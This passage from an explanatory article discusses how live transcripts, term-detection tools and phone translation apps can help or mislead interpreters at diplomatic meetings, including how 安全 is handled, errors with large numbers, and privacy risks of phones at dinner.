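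Interpreters may gain more from a live transcript in the booth. They tend to omit details and list items, which software usually keeps, so a glance at the text could help them recover a missed item. Half of the interpretations in Ding's test came from people who had such a transcript, but she leaves its effect to a separate study. A transcript can also mislead a tired interpreter, who may hear "leads" correctly but doubt it after seeing "leaks" on the screen.

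A simpler tool detects terms from the delegations' approved list and shows their translations. When an American says "token", the screen shows 词元 (*ciyuan*). When a Chinese speaker says 安全, it should show both "safety" and "security", because choosing one would make a guess look official. Prompts for large numbers would be especially useful, but WHO found that its software often got figures wrong, particularly those with many zeros, so the interpreter's colleague should still write the numbers down.

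Automatic interpretation is most tempting at meals, because they often have no interpreter. ITU's planned tests of the software include discussions at several tables. But people at dinner joke, talk over each other and mention local dishes, all of which AIIC's conditions would exclude. A phone on the table may also send the conversation to the same servers that the delegations kept out of the meeting room.

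Two participants can reasonably use a phone to translate a conversation about their children or the food, where a mistake would probably do little harm. They should speak one sentence at a time and wait for the translation. If the conversation turns to what either government might accept, they should find someone bilingual instead.
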